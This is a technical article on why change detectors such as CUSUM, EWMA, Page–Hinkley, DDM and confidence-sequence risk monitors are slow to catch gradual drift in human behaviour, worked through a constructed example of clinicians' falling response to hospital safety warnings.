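# Slow Drift in Human Behaviour and the Change Detectors That Miss It

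## Sudden change, slow change and what an alarm compares

Concept drift, a term from machine learning, is a change over time in the process that generates a stream of data, so that a model fitted earlier no longer describes it. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, gives the examples of spammers who rewrite their messages until an old filter lets them through and customers whose preferences change as prices and fashions change. Models of how people respond to a system become outdated in the same way. A safety argument based on such a model can stop being valid while people still rely on it.

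### Safety arguments with people in them

A model of human responses describes what people do when a system prompts, warns or obstructs them. It can be a single probability. In an example from *YAP* (2020), a tool for designing safety controllers, the operator of a work cell enters it on 20% of the occasions when they should stay out. Fuller models break an operator's job into tasks. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes how engineers write these models in special task languages and translate them into a form that a program can check.

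*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews a large family of methods in which a program checks whether a model that includes probabilities has a stated property, for instance that a server answers late at most 2% of the time. With the operator's chance of walking in set at 20%, such a program can calculate the probability of injury. If the operator later walks in 35% of the time, the calculation is still correct for the original model, but that model no longer matches the work cell.

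In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build a research programme on proofs of this kind. They acknowledge that a proof holds only relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. In many cases that description has to cover human behaviour. The same condition applies to evidence from testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, that supports a low failure rate only while other drivers behave as they did during the test, and they may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to discount a proof for doubt about its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee over n steps shrinks to (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 1%, that is about 37% after a hundred steps. But ε has to stay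 valid for all n steps, and such a value is hard to supply when behaviour is drifting.

A modeller can allow for some change in behaviour by proving the conclusion for a range of behaviours instead of a single number. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent walking along a line. The agent's intended step succeeds 75% of the time, and the model allows any rate from 65% to 85%. A wind then pushes the agent to the right, so that steps to the right succeed 95% of the time and steps to the left 55%. Both figures lie outside the range, so conclusions proved from the model no longer apply. The model's tolerance is the largest departure from the validated behaviour at which the conclusion still holds. A program called a run-time monitor checks that behaviour stays within this tolerance by watching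 the system in use, and it raises an alarm when observations and model disagree.

### A hospital warning system

The numbers from here on come from a constructed example. A hospital's software gives clinicians 200 warnings a week about hazards to patients. At validation, clinicians act on 50% of them. The safety argument holds only if they act on at least 42%, because below that too many hazards go uncorrected. The tolerance is therefore a drop of 8 percentage points.

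After validation, the rate falls steadily by 0.42 percentage points a week, reaching 35% after 36 weeks. It drops below 42% after about 19 weeks, so the safety argument is false for the remaining 17 weeks of the decline.

The 50% and the 35% are based on a real clinical study, which comes up again in the discussion of people who get used to a system. The weekly volume, the tolerance and the straight line are invented. Hospitals do measure the share of alerts that staff complete. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* followed two alerts in cancer clinics for 12 months, partly to learn whether that share changed over time.

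### Three shapes of drift

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint probability of cases and their outcomes, P(X, Y). Drift has occurred if that probability differs between two times. The definition does not specify how the change unfolds, and researchers have named several patterns.

Abrupt drift is a jump from one stable state to another between consecutive observations. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of shopping habits when the COVID-19 pandemic arrived. In gradual drift, cases from the old and the new state are mixed, with the new ones increasingly common. An example is the spread of bank cards with chips. Each card either has a chip or lacks one, and the kinds of fraud that chips make possible take a growing share of all fraud until every customer has a new card. Incremental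 drift is a continuous movement through many intermediate states, with no clear before and after. An example would be drivers cutting in front of autonomous cars a little more boldly each month.

Authors use "incremental" and "gradual" inconsistently. The chip card example comes from Webb and colleagues, who call it "incremental", their word for any steady progress from one state towards another. They call a mixture of two states "probabilistic" drift. The MOA chapter treats "gradual or incremental" as one type. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found that some authors treat incremental drift as a sub-type of gradual drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, describe the intermediate states of incremental drift as a mixture of the old and the new, which is how others define gradual drift. The definitions above agree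 with those of Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes the same distinction in causal terms. In incremental drift the parameters of one causal model change smoothly, while in gradual drift two distinct models coexist.

A monitor that tracks only a weekly percentage may be unable to distinguish incremental drift from gradual drift. If every clinician in the hospital becomes slightly less responsive each week, the drift is incremental, and the share of warnings acted on might fall in a straight line from 50% to 35%. If clinicians instead switch one at a time, a few each week, from acting on 50% of warnings to acting on 35%, the drift is gradual. The overall rate still falls along the same line (it is 42.5% when half of them have switched), and the safety argument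 fails on the same date. Only separate records for each clinician could distinguish the two.

### Who arrives and how they respond

The rate can also fall without any change in how people respond. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the hospital's warnings concern severe hazards and half concern minor ones, and that clinicians act on 70% of the severe warnings and 30% of the minor ones. The overall rate is 50%. If a software update reduces the severe share from 50% to 30%, the overall rate drops to 42%, even though every clinician responds to each kind of warning as before.

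Statisticians write the mix of arriving cases as P(X) and the response to a given case as P(Y | X). Many authors call a change in P(X) "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift. Webb and colleagues illustrate virtual drift with a business whose customer base ages or moves, and real drift with a change in tax law, after which the same taxpayer may no longer count as compliant. Cerqueira and colleagues note that a monitor can detect virtual drift from the arriving cases alone, but detecting real drift typically requires knowing the outcomes. The hospital can look for either kind, since its records can show both the warning and what the clinician did about it.

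The two kinds of change can also affect each other. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible reasons why clinicians override alerts: overload from the amount and complexity of their work, and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. If overload is a cause, a change in what arrives will also change how people respond. In the running example, the mix of warnings and the workload stay fixed, so the whole decline is a change in response.

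### The four parts of a monitor

Every monitor needs a measured quantity, a reference to compare it with, a statistic that measures the difference between them, and an alarm threshold, the value of the statistic at which the monitor reports a change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) divides the work slightly differently, into four stages: select the data, summarise them, compute how dissimilar the summaries are, and put that dissimilarity on a common scale, often with a statistical test. Lu and colleagues give a similar scheme but require the test, because without it nobody can tell a real change from noise or an unlucky sample.

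The simplest monitor for the hospital would compare the share of warnings acted on this week with the 50% found at validation, and raise an alarm when the shortfall is too large to be explained by chance. The 50% is a fixed reference, which the hospital sets once and never updates. A moving reference, such as the average of the past two months, follows recent behaviour instead. Hinder and colleagues describe both kinds, along with a third that starts at a fixed date and grows as new data arrive. The choice makes little difference when the monitor goes live, but months into a slow decline, a moving reference has itself declined, so the monitor measures a smaller drop than the full drop since validation.

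To decide how large a shortfall chance can produce, the hospital needs the standard error of a proportion, which measures how far an observed percentage typically strays from the true one. For a true rate p and n observations it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is about 0.035, or 3.5 points. If nothing has changed, the rate will be between 46.5% and 53.5% in roughly two weeks out of three, and outside 43% to 57% in about one week in twenty. The drift lowers the rate by 0.42 points a week, an eighth of one standard error. In nearly half of the weeks during the decline, the observed rate would be no lower than in the week before.

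The formula assumes that warnings are independent, so it may well understate the noise. The MOA chapter points out that this assumption is often dubious for data streams, because related events come in bursts. For example, one overworked clinician might dismiss thirty warnings in an afternoon. Collecting more data reduces the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many warnings.

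### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A monitor can raise an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm), fail to raise one when something has changed (a missed change), or raise one late (delay). With the same data, reducing one of these problems tends to make another worse.

The weekly check makes the trade visible. Set the alarm threshold at two standard errors below the reference, and the alarm sounds in any week under 42.9%. With no drift at all, that happens about once a year. If the true rate has sunk to 42%, a given week has a 59% chance of triggering it. Set the threshold at three standard errors instead, and the line moves down to 39.4%. False alarms now come about once in 16 years, but a week in which the true rate is 42% has only a 22% chance of causing an alarm. The line that triggers the stricter alarm lies below the line at which the safety argument fails. (A slow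 decline gives the monitor a fresh chance every week, so these single-week figures do not settle when the first alarm would come.)

Small risks of false alarm add up over a long deployment. Over two years without drift, the looser rule has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm and the stricter rule about 11%. Kurečka and colleagues therefore require a monitor's probability of ever raising a false alarm to stay below a chosen limit, however long the system runs.

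Missed changes are harder to bound. Hinder and colleagues note that no finite amount of data is enough to detect every change, because a smaller change always needs more. They choose to control false alarms instead, partly because, they argue, missing a very mild drift usually does less harm. That reasoning suits a small change that stays small, but the hospital's drift, though mild in any one week, adds up to the whole tolerance after 19 weeks.

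The measured delay of an alarm depends on when counting starts. The benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues covers abrupt and gradual drift but not incremental drift. It counts an alarm as correct if it comes at any point during the transition or within a set allowance after its end. This rule is sensible for comparing detectors, but applied to the hospital it would accept an alarm in week 30, when the safety argument had been false for 11 weeks. A safety argument needs an alarm early enough for someone to act before behaviour leaves the tolerance, which here happens in week 19.

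The average run length, a common summary of both false alarms and delay, is the average number of observations before a detector alarms, with or without a real change. The MOA chapter defines it for a change of a given size, but the hospital's drift has no single size. The drop is under half a point in the first week, 8 points by week 19 and 15 points by week 36. A detector that quickly reports a sustained 8-point drop may have had a much smaller drop to detect for most of those 19 weeks. The remaining questions are whether the rate can cross the 42% line without an alarm, and which choices of quantity, reference, statistic and threshold determine whether it does.

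## Deciding what to measure and how much change the model can bear

### From an assumption to a number with a limit

Assumptions about people, such as that clinicians respond to warnings, often start out vague. To monitor such an assumption, the hospital has to work backwards from its conclusion. The 42% line comes from a limit of 116 uncorrected hazards among each week's 200. In statistical terms, the loss is 1 for a warning the clinician ignores and 0 for one the clinician acts on, and the risk is the expected loss. The risk was 50% at validation, and its limit is 58%.

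The hospital could easily miss a fall in how often clinicians act on warnings if it monitors only the accuracy of the program that predicts their responses. Suppose half the warnings are severe and half are minor, and the program gives severe warnings a 70% chance of action and minor ones a 30% chance. At validation, clinicians act on 70% of severe warnings and ignore 70% of minor ones, so the program is right 70% of the time. Now suppose both response rates fall by 15 points, to 55% and 15%. The program is then right about 55% of severe warnings and 85% of minor ones, so its overall accuracy is still 70%, even though the overall response rate has dropped from 50% to 35%.

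Some assumptions need two numbers. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitors models that predict which homeowners will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, but the model may still be as good as before at telling who will. Xu writes the chance that borrower i repays early in month t as

$$P(Y_{it}=1)=\sigma(\alpha_t+\beta_t\theta_{it})$$

Here θ is the model's score in log-odds, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The level α raises or lowers every borrower's chance of repaying early, while the slope β measures how strongly the score separates early repayers from other borrowers. The level may move by 0.10 in either direction. The slope was 0.759 in data from 2001 to 2003, and Xu sets its limit at 0.646, which is 0.10 below the lower end of a 95% interval around that estimate. To test the slope alone, Xu takes the month's number of early repayments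 as given and examines only which borrowers made them, so the level cancels out of the calculation.

### Any change, or enough change to matter

With enough data, a test can detect any change, however small. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model whose accuracy slips from 95% to 94.9%, and argues for testing whether a change exceeds a tolerable size. The hospital collects 20,800 warnings in two years. If the response rate settled at 49%, the two-year average would be nearly three standard errors below 50%, and a test for any change would probably raise an alarm about a harmless drop.

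The two kinds of test can disagree about the same data. Xu applied both to loan records from January 2016 to August 2025, using a model frozen in 2015. A rule for detecting any change in the slope raised an alarm in April 2018, but the test against the limit of 0.646 never did. The estimated slope over the whole period was 0.760, well within tolerance. Both that estimate and the test against the limit pool every month since 2016, so they are weaker evidence about the latest months. The test of the level had already raised an alarm in January 2018. In Xu's scheme, that calls for correcting how many early repayments the model predicts, not reviewing how it ranks borrowers.

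A test designed to catch any change, harmful or harmless, may still miss slow drift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tried a family of such tests called conformal test martingales. These rank each new case by how badly the model did on it compared with all earlier cases, and accumulate evidence when the ranks stop looking random. In one simulation the share of one class rose gradually from 10% to 45%, which did no real harm to the model's accuracy, and in another it rose at the same pace from 50% to 85%, which did serious harm. The tests behaved much the same in both, and they consistently detected only a drift that moved in large steps. Podkopaev and Ramdas also warn that the evidence can shrink again if the change persists, because the earlier cases used for comparison then include cases from after the change.

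### A tolerance test that can run continuously

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test with the tolerance built in. Let R_S be the model's original risk and R_T its risk in use. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0: R_T \le R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}} \qquad H_1: R_T > R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Neither risk is known exactly, but a validation sample gives an upper confidence bound U on the original risk, and deployment data give a lower confidence bound L on the current one. The monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance. The increase is then too large even if the original risk was as high as U and the current risk is as low as L. If the limit is absolute, like the hospital's 42%, the monitor can compare L with it directly and doesn't need U.

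The lower bound has to survive constant checking. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size that the analyst fixed in advance, and with daily recalculation the risk adds up, as it did for the weekly check. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with high probability:

$$P(\text{at some time } t,\; L_t > R_T)\le\delta$$

If U has its own error probability, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of that probability and δ, however long the system runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared ordinary bounds with a confidence sequence on simulated yes-or-no data with a true rate of 60%. Under repeated checking, ordinary bounds with a nominal error of 10% were soon wrong far more often than that, while the confidence sequence stayed within 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks also controls false alarms, but it gave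 looser bounds, which delay alarms.

In their main simulation, they estimated the original risk from 1,000 cases, set a tolerance of 5 points, and fed the monitor up to 2,000 cases from a changed population. Larger increases in risk led to earlier alarms, and bounds that adapt to the variance of the data needed fewer cases than cruder ones. They then tested image classifiers on distorted pictures. For handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, only shifting the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. When they added three levels of fog to photographs, only the thickest consistently caused an alarm. These results support measuring harm directly instead of judging it from how different the data look. But in the image experiments the change was already present at the first observation, so we can learn little from them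 about slow drift.

### The weakness of averaging since deployment

Podkopaev and Ramdas do expect real data to drift slowly, and their limit on false alarms holds under any pattern of drift. Under drift, however, the quantity they test is no longer the current risk. It is the running risk, the average of the risks at all times since deployment:

$$R^{(t)}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}R_i$$

If the risk rises steadily by b a week, it has risen by bt after t weeks, but its average over those weeks has risen by only bt/2. The running average therefore takes about twice as long as the current value to reach any given limit. The table applies this to the hospital, assuming that the response rate stays at 35% once it reaches that level.

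| Week | Current response rate | Average since deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| 19 | 42.1% | 46.0% |
| 36 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| 39 | 35.0% | 41.9% |
| 49 | 35.0% | 40.5% |

The current rate falls below the 42% line in week 19, and the safety argument fails at that point. The average is still above the line when the decline ends in week 36, and crosses it only in week 39. The alarm comes later still, because the test has to allow for chance. After 10,000 warnings, a typical confidence sequence with a 5% error probability has a margin of about 1.5 points, so the average must fall to about 40.5%. That happens around week 49, some 30 weeks after the safety argument failed.

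A period of good response rates before the decline makes the delay longer. If the response rate had held at 50% for a year before the same decline began, the current rate would fall below 42% in week 71, but the running average wouldn't until week 150. The test would raise no alarm for the year and a half in between, which is correct for a test defined on the running average.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the tolerance is meant to limit. If the hospital's argument limited the total number of uncorrected hazards over the whole deployment, the running average would be the correct quantity to monitor. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the running average because they want to detect persistent degradation rather than momentary violations. But the hospital's argument depends on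 the weekly rate, and a steady decline is persistent long before the running average shows it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy: start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts in week 25 doesn't average in the good early months. However, the guarantee against false alarms is weaker. With δ at 5%, a single test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas weekly restarts guarantee only that false alarms are at least 20 weeks apart on average. To raise that average to ten years, the hospital would need a δ of about 0.2% for each test. By a rough calculation, the alarm would then come around week 35, about 14 weeks sooner than with the single test but still 16 weeks too late.

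Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment instead of its average. Their statistic works like a gambler's wealth. It starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(z-\varepsilon)$$

where z is the loss, ε the limit and λ the size of the bet. With the hospital's limit of 0.58 and a bet of 0.1, an ignored warning multiplies the wealth by 1.042 and a warning acted on multiplies it by 0.942. As long as clinicians ignore no more than 58% of warnings, the wealth cannot be expected to grow. If they ignore 65%, it roughly triples in a typical week. An alarm at a wealth of 10 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 10%.

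Past losses can still affect detection through the size of the bet. Timans and colleagues set the bet, λ, from the average of past losses, and it stays at zero while that average is below the limit. If the hospital used its entire history for that average, it would not start betting until week 39. They offer a sliding window that drops old observations, and note that a shorter window reacts faster but makes false alarms more likely. In experiments that included a slowly decaying ship's turbine, their method had the shortest delays among those with a guarantee against false alarms. Their theoretical bound on the delay grows with the length of the good period before the change.

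Heinrichs estimates the current value by fitting a short straight line to the observations around each moment, giving nearby ones more weight. Unlike an average, the line can follow a slope. The method raises an alarm when the estimate differs from the baseline by more than the tolerance plus a margin for chance. In simulations with constant quality, it kept false alarms below the intended 5%, while a t-test without a correction for repeated checking raised false alarms in about 80% of runs. The method's guarantee holds only if change is smooth, there is plenty of data and the end date is set in advance. The standard CUSUM schemes in the comparison, which add up deviations from a baseline, could test only whether there had been any change, not whether it exceeded a tolerance.

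### When outcomes arrive late or never

All these tests require data on what people did. The hospital's software records a click when a clinician marks a warning as dealt with, but suppose that only a review of the patient's chart can show whether the clinician corrected the hazard. If reviews take six weeks, every alarm comes six weeks later, and the rate falls another 2.5 points in the meantime. If reviewers can read only 20 charts a week, the standard error of a week's result is about 11 points instead of 3.5. Such delays and errors make it tempting to monitor something easier to measure.

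Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, monitor a model in use without needing outcomes for new cases. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each case, and use older cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off for high estimates. The monitor then tracks the share of new cases above the cut-off, subtracts the share of mistaken flags found in the older data, and compares the running average with its original level. The second model can be fairly inaccurate because it only has to separate large errors from small ones.

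The guarantee against false alarms assumes that mistaken flags are, on average, no more common in use than in the older data. Amoukou and colleagues report that this held in about half of their experiments and that the excess in the others was often below one percentage point. On artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On American census data, with models trained in one state and applied to other states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts with about 2% false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, when applied directly to the estimated errors, detected only 1%.

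Slow changes in behaviour pose a more basic difficulty, because the second model uses only the arriving cases. In the hospital, clinicians respond less over time while the mix of warnings stays the same. The share of flagged cases therefore stays the same too, and the test can't detect the decline at any point. The assumption about mistaken flags still holds, because more of the flagged warnings now do go uncorrected, but it only guards against false alarms and doesn't help the hospital catch changes the test misses.

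*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an index that requires outcomes, because it is one minus the probability that a classifier gave to the true answer. If a program correctly predicts that clinicians will act, with 95% confidence one month and 60% the next, its error rate stays the same but the index rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The detector divides recent data at every possible point and uses a chi-square test to compare the index before and after each one. Lu and colleagues prove that if the index's histogram, with all the errors in one bin, is identical in two periods, then the error rate is too, but the histograms can differ even when the error rate is the same.

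With classifiers that learned continually, the detector led to the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons with older detectors. Accuracy here measures how well a program adapts, not whether an alarm comes in time. The detector also tests for any change, however small, and does not correct for the many comparisons it makes. It would miss the hospital's decline in the prediction program example, because 70% of cases have an index of 0.3 and 30% have an index of 0.7 both before and after the response rate falls.

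Zhang and colleagues combine a few true outcomes with many estimated ones. Suppose a hospital has 200 warnings. Reviewers read the charts for 20 of them, chosen at random, and the hospital has only clicks for the other 180. Clinicians clicked on 90 of those 180 (50%). In the 20 reviewed cases, they clicked on 11 (55%) but corrected only 9 hazards (45%). Clicks overstate the true rate by 10 points in the reviewed cases, so the estimate becomes 50% − 10% = 40%. This adjustment makes the estimate right on average, even if the substitute is poor. A good substitute makes the estimate more precise, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner.

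The gain in their experiments was modest. In one test, each step had one true outcome and 15 estimated ones, and the pictures grew steadily noisier. The risk crossed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true outcomes at about step 800. A monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which uses no outcomes, raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. All of these monitors test the running average, so better estimates of the outcomes do not remove the delay that averaging causes.

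The choice of method matters most when the relation between the substitute and the behaviour changes. Suppose clinicians keep clicking on 50% of warnings while the share of hazards they correct falls to 35%. A monitor of clicks would show no change. In the combined method, the gap between clicks and chart reviews would grow to 15 points, and the method's adjustment for that gap would grow too. The method can also give clicks less weight as they become less informative. Zhang and colleagues set this weight from the recent relation between estimated and true losses. If that relation disappears, the weight falls towards zero and the monitor relies on the reviewed charts alone. Alarms then come later, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

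This requires the hospital to keep reviewing a random sample of current charts. If it reused the correction from validation, when clicks and reviews agreed, it would subtract nothing and still report 50%.

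## Choosing a detector: how standard methods respond to a slope

Once the hospital has a weekly rate it trusts, it needs a rule for deciding when a series of rates should raise an alarm. Most such rules began in factories, where engineers tuned them for jumps because they wanted to know when a machine had slipped out of adjustment. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, observed that the rules' behaviour after a jump was well documented, although the real fault is often gradual.

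The rules are easier to compare on a common scale. If clinicians act on a share x of the warnings in week t, the shortfall in standard errors is

$$z_t=\frac{50\%-x_t}{3.54\text{ points}}$$

The shortfall is 0 at 50% and 2.26 at the 42% line. It grows by b = 0.42/3.54, or about 0.119, each week. The alarm times below assume a smooth decline, in which each week's rate equals its expected value. A later comparison shows that noise changes some of these times a good deal.

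### One week at a time

The simplest rule is the single-point control chart, or Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when

$$z_t>3$$

This is the stricter of the two weekly checks described earlier, with its alarm line at 39.4%. It suits large jumps. If the response rate fell overnight to 35%, the chart would raise an alarm in the first week about nine times in ten. If the rate fell only to 42%, the chart would have a 22% chance of raising an alarm each week, so the average wait would be four to five weeks.

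On the slope, the expected rate reaches 39.4% in about week 25, six weeks after the safety argument fails. The chart uses only each week's own data, so the growing shortfall over the previous 24 weeks adds nothing to the evidence in week 25.

Engineers often add "runs rules", which signal when several points form a pattern, such as eight in a row on the same side of the target. *Extending zone rules to detect process drift* reports simulations of 613 extra rules on drifts of 0.0003 to 0.03 standard errors per sample. Of these, 87 detected a wide range of drifts effectively, but only 13 made the chart more than 10% more sensitive after adjusting for extra false alarms. Redesigning the single-point test for trends helps even less. In *Run Length Comparisons of Shewhart X Charts*, charts designed for maximum power against shifts and trends performed almost identically to the plain chart. Runs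 rules outperformed both types of chart when the change was small.

### Adding up small shortfalls

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of shortfalls. Each week it adds the new shortfall, subtracts an allowance k, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

It raises an alarm when the total S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls S back towards zero while nothing is wrong, and only a shortfall larger than k can keep it rising. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, a jump to 42% adds about 1.76 a week, so S passes 5 in the third week.

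On a slope, the expected shortfall after t weeks is bt. The total stays near zero until bt reaches k, which takes k/b weeks. After a further u weeks the shortfall exceeds the allowance by bu, and the total has grown to about bu²/2. Setting that equal to h gives u = √(2h/b), so the alarm comes at about

$$t_{\text{alarm}}\approx\frac{k}{b}+\sqrt{\frac{2h}{b}}$$

For the hospital this is 4.2 + 9.2 = 13.4 weeks. Multiplying by b gives the change that has accumulated by then:

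$$b\,t_{\text{alarm}}\approx k+\sqrt{2hb}$$

That is 1.59 standard errors, or 5.6 points. The true response rate is about 44.4%, and the hospital has five or six weeks left before the rate falls to 42%.

The change that accumulates before the alarm gets smaller as b gets smaller. If the decline were ten times slower, at about two points a year, the alarm would take 71 weeks, but the rate would have fallen by only 3 points by then and would not reach the 42% line for more than two further years. Slowness alone therefore does not prevent a CUSUM with a fixed target from detecting a drift in time. With these settings, only drifts faster than roughly 1.1 points a week cross the tolerance before the alarm, and the alarm is then late by weeks rather than months.

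A small change that levels off is harder to detect than a slow one that continues. In *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) analysed changes that eventually settle at a steady level. The detection delay grows in proportion to h divided by the excess if that level is above the allowance, but exponentially with h if it is below. This matters little in the hospital, because an allowance of half a standard error is only 1.8 points.

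This matters more with only 20 chart reviews a week, when the standard error is 11 points. The same allowance is then 5.6 points, and the smooth decline triggers an alarm only in about week 30 (nearer week 25 with noise included). The clinicians' behaviour is no different, but the detector's settings are in units of noise and the tolerance is in percentage points, so with noisier data the same settings correspond to a much larger loss of response.

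The textbook way to choose the allowance k is to set it at half the jump that matters most. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this gives the shortest delay for that jump among all charts with the same rate of false alarms. On this scale, the single-point chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so it is ideal for a jump of six standard errors, or 21 points in the hospital.

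Following that advice with the hospital's tolerance as the jump would give k = 1.13. For one false alarm per 1,000 weeks, the limits Bourazas tabulates imply an h of about 2.4, and the formula then puts the alarm in about week 16. At the same false alarm rate, k = 0.5 requires h = 5.07 and puts the alarm in week 13 or 14, while k = 0.1 requires h = 14.8 and puts it in about week 17. The shortfall is smaller than the tolerance for most of the decline, so an allowance chosen for a jump of that size discards several weeks of useful evidence.

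A fixed target also has to be accurate. Suppose the hospital's 50% target came from only 1,000 warnings at validation. That estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been 48.4%. The weekly shortfall would then average 0.45 without any drift, almost cancelling the allowance. The average time between false alarms would fall from about 18 years to less than one, by an approximation that Bourazas gives.

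### Giving recent weeks more weight

An EWMA chart, from "exponentially weighted moving average", smooths the shortfalls:

$$Z_t=(1-\lambda)Z_{t-1}+\lambda z_t,\qquad Z_0=0$$

The weight λ controls how quickly the influence of old weeks fades. The chart raises an alarm when Z exceeds L times its own standard deviation. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, give that standard deviation, for shortfalls with a standard deviation of 1, as

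$$\sigma_{Z_t}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right)}$$

With λ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the exponentially weighted moving average settles at 0.23 times that of a single point. A limit of L = 2.7 therefore puts the alarm threshold 0.62 single-point standard deviations below the target. That is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the single-point chart. Smoothing removes enough noise for the chart to detect a small shortfall.

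The price is a lag. On a slope, the smoothed shortfall after t weeks is

$$Z_t=b\left[t-\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^t\right)\right]$$

With λ = 0.1, the smoothed value eventually trails the true one by nine weeks. But the threshold is so close to the target that the chart still raises an alarm in week 12, when the smoothed rate is 47.7% and the true rate is 45%. A jump to 42% takes four weeks to detect, one week longer than with CUSUM.

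The weight can be interpreted only together with the interval between observations. Ross and colleagues apply their chart to a classifier's errors one case at a time, and find that λ = 0.2 works well across many problems. If the hospital used that weight on single warnings, the average would be about as noisy as a plain average of nine warnings, with a standard deviation of almost 17 points, which is larger than the full 15-point decline. Ross and colleagues also use one false alarm per 1,000 observations as an example setting, which would give the hospital a false alarm every five weeks.

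Unlike the standard chart, theirs also estimates the original error rate by the average of all observations so far, because that rate is usually unknown in a data stream. The recent average and the overall average separate quickly after a jump, which is the kind of change they assume for most of the paper, but during a slow decline both averages fall, so they separate more slowly.

### When the target is the average so far

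Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, has the same moving reference. Let d be the shortfall measured from the average of all weeks up to the present one instead of from 50%. The method computes

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(d_i-k)$$

and raises an alarm when m has risen more than h above its lowest value so far. Subtracting the lowest value has the same effect as resetting a CUSUM to zero, so with a fixed target the two methods would be identical. Page–Hinkley avoids the problem of a wrong target, because it needs no target from validation, and it was meant to find a jump in the average of a signal.

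If monitoring starts just as the decline does, the average moves half as fast as the current rate, like the running risk. The gap between the two is about bt/2, so the method effectively faces a slope half as steep. Replacing b with b/2 in the CUSUM formula gives

$$t_{\text{alarm}}\approx\frac{2k}{b}+2\sqrt{\frac{h}{b}}$$

With the same k and h, the alarm comes in week 21 or 22 instead of week 13 or 14. By then, the rate has fallen by 9 points and the safety argument has been false for two or three weeks. For very slow drifts, the change needed before the total starts to rise also doubles, from k to 2k.

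A long stable period helps Page–Hinkley, because an average over a long history changes slowly. After a year at 50%, the method would raise an alarm 14 weeks into the decline, almost as soon as the fixed-target CUSUM. It would detect a jump to 42% in three weeks. The risk of missing a decline is greatest when people start to adapt as soon as the system arrives.

### Detectors built for classifiers

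Machine-learning researchers developed DDM, the Drift Detection Method, to monitor a classifier's errors. After i cases it computes the error rate since the start, p, and the standard error of that proportion, s. It also remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when

$$p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$$

and reports drift when the 2 becomes a 3. The reasoning is that a classifier's error rate should fall as it learns from a stable stream, so a clear rise above the best level suggests that the stream has changed.

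The hospital should count every ignored warning as an error instead of measuring its prediction program's accuracy, which can hide the decline. DDM then has a sensible reference, because the lowest error rate it has recorded does not change as the decline continues. However, its estimate of the current error rate lags because it averages every case since the start.

A longer stable history has two opposing effects on that comparison. It tightens the threshold, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. But it also makes each new week a smaller part of the average, and this dilution grows in proportion to the number of cases. Dilution eventually outweighs the tighter threshold, so the delay grows roughly with the square root of the length of the stable period for a jump, and roughly with its fourth root for a slope.

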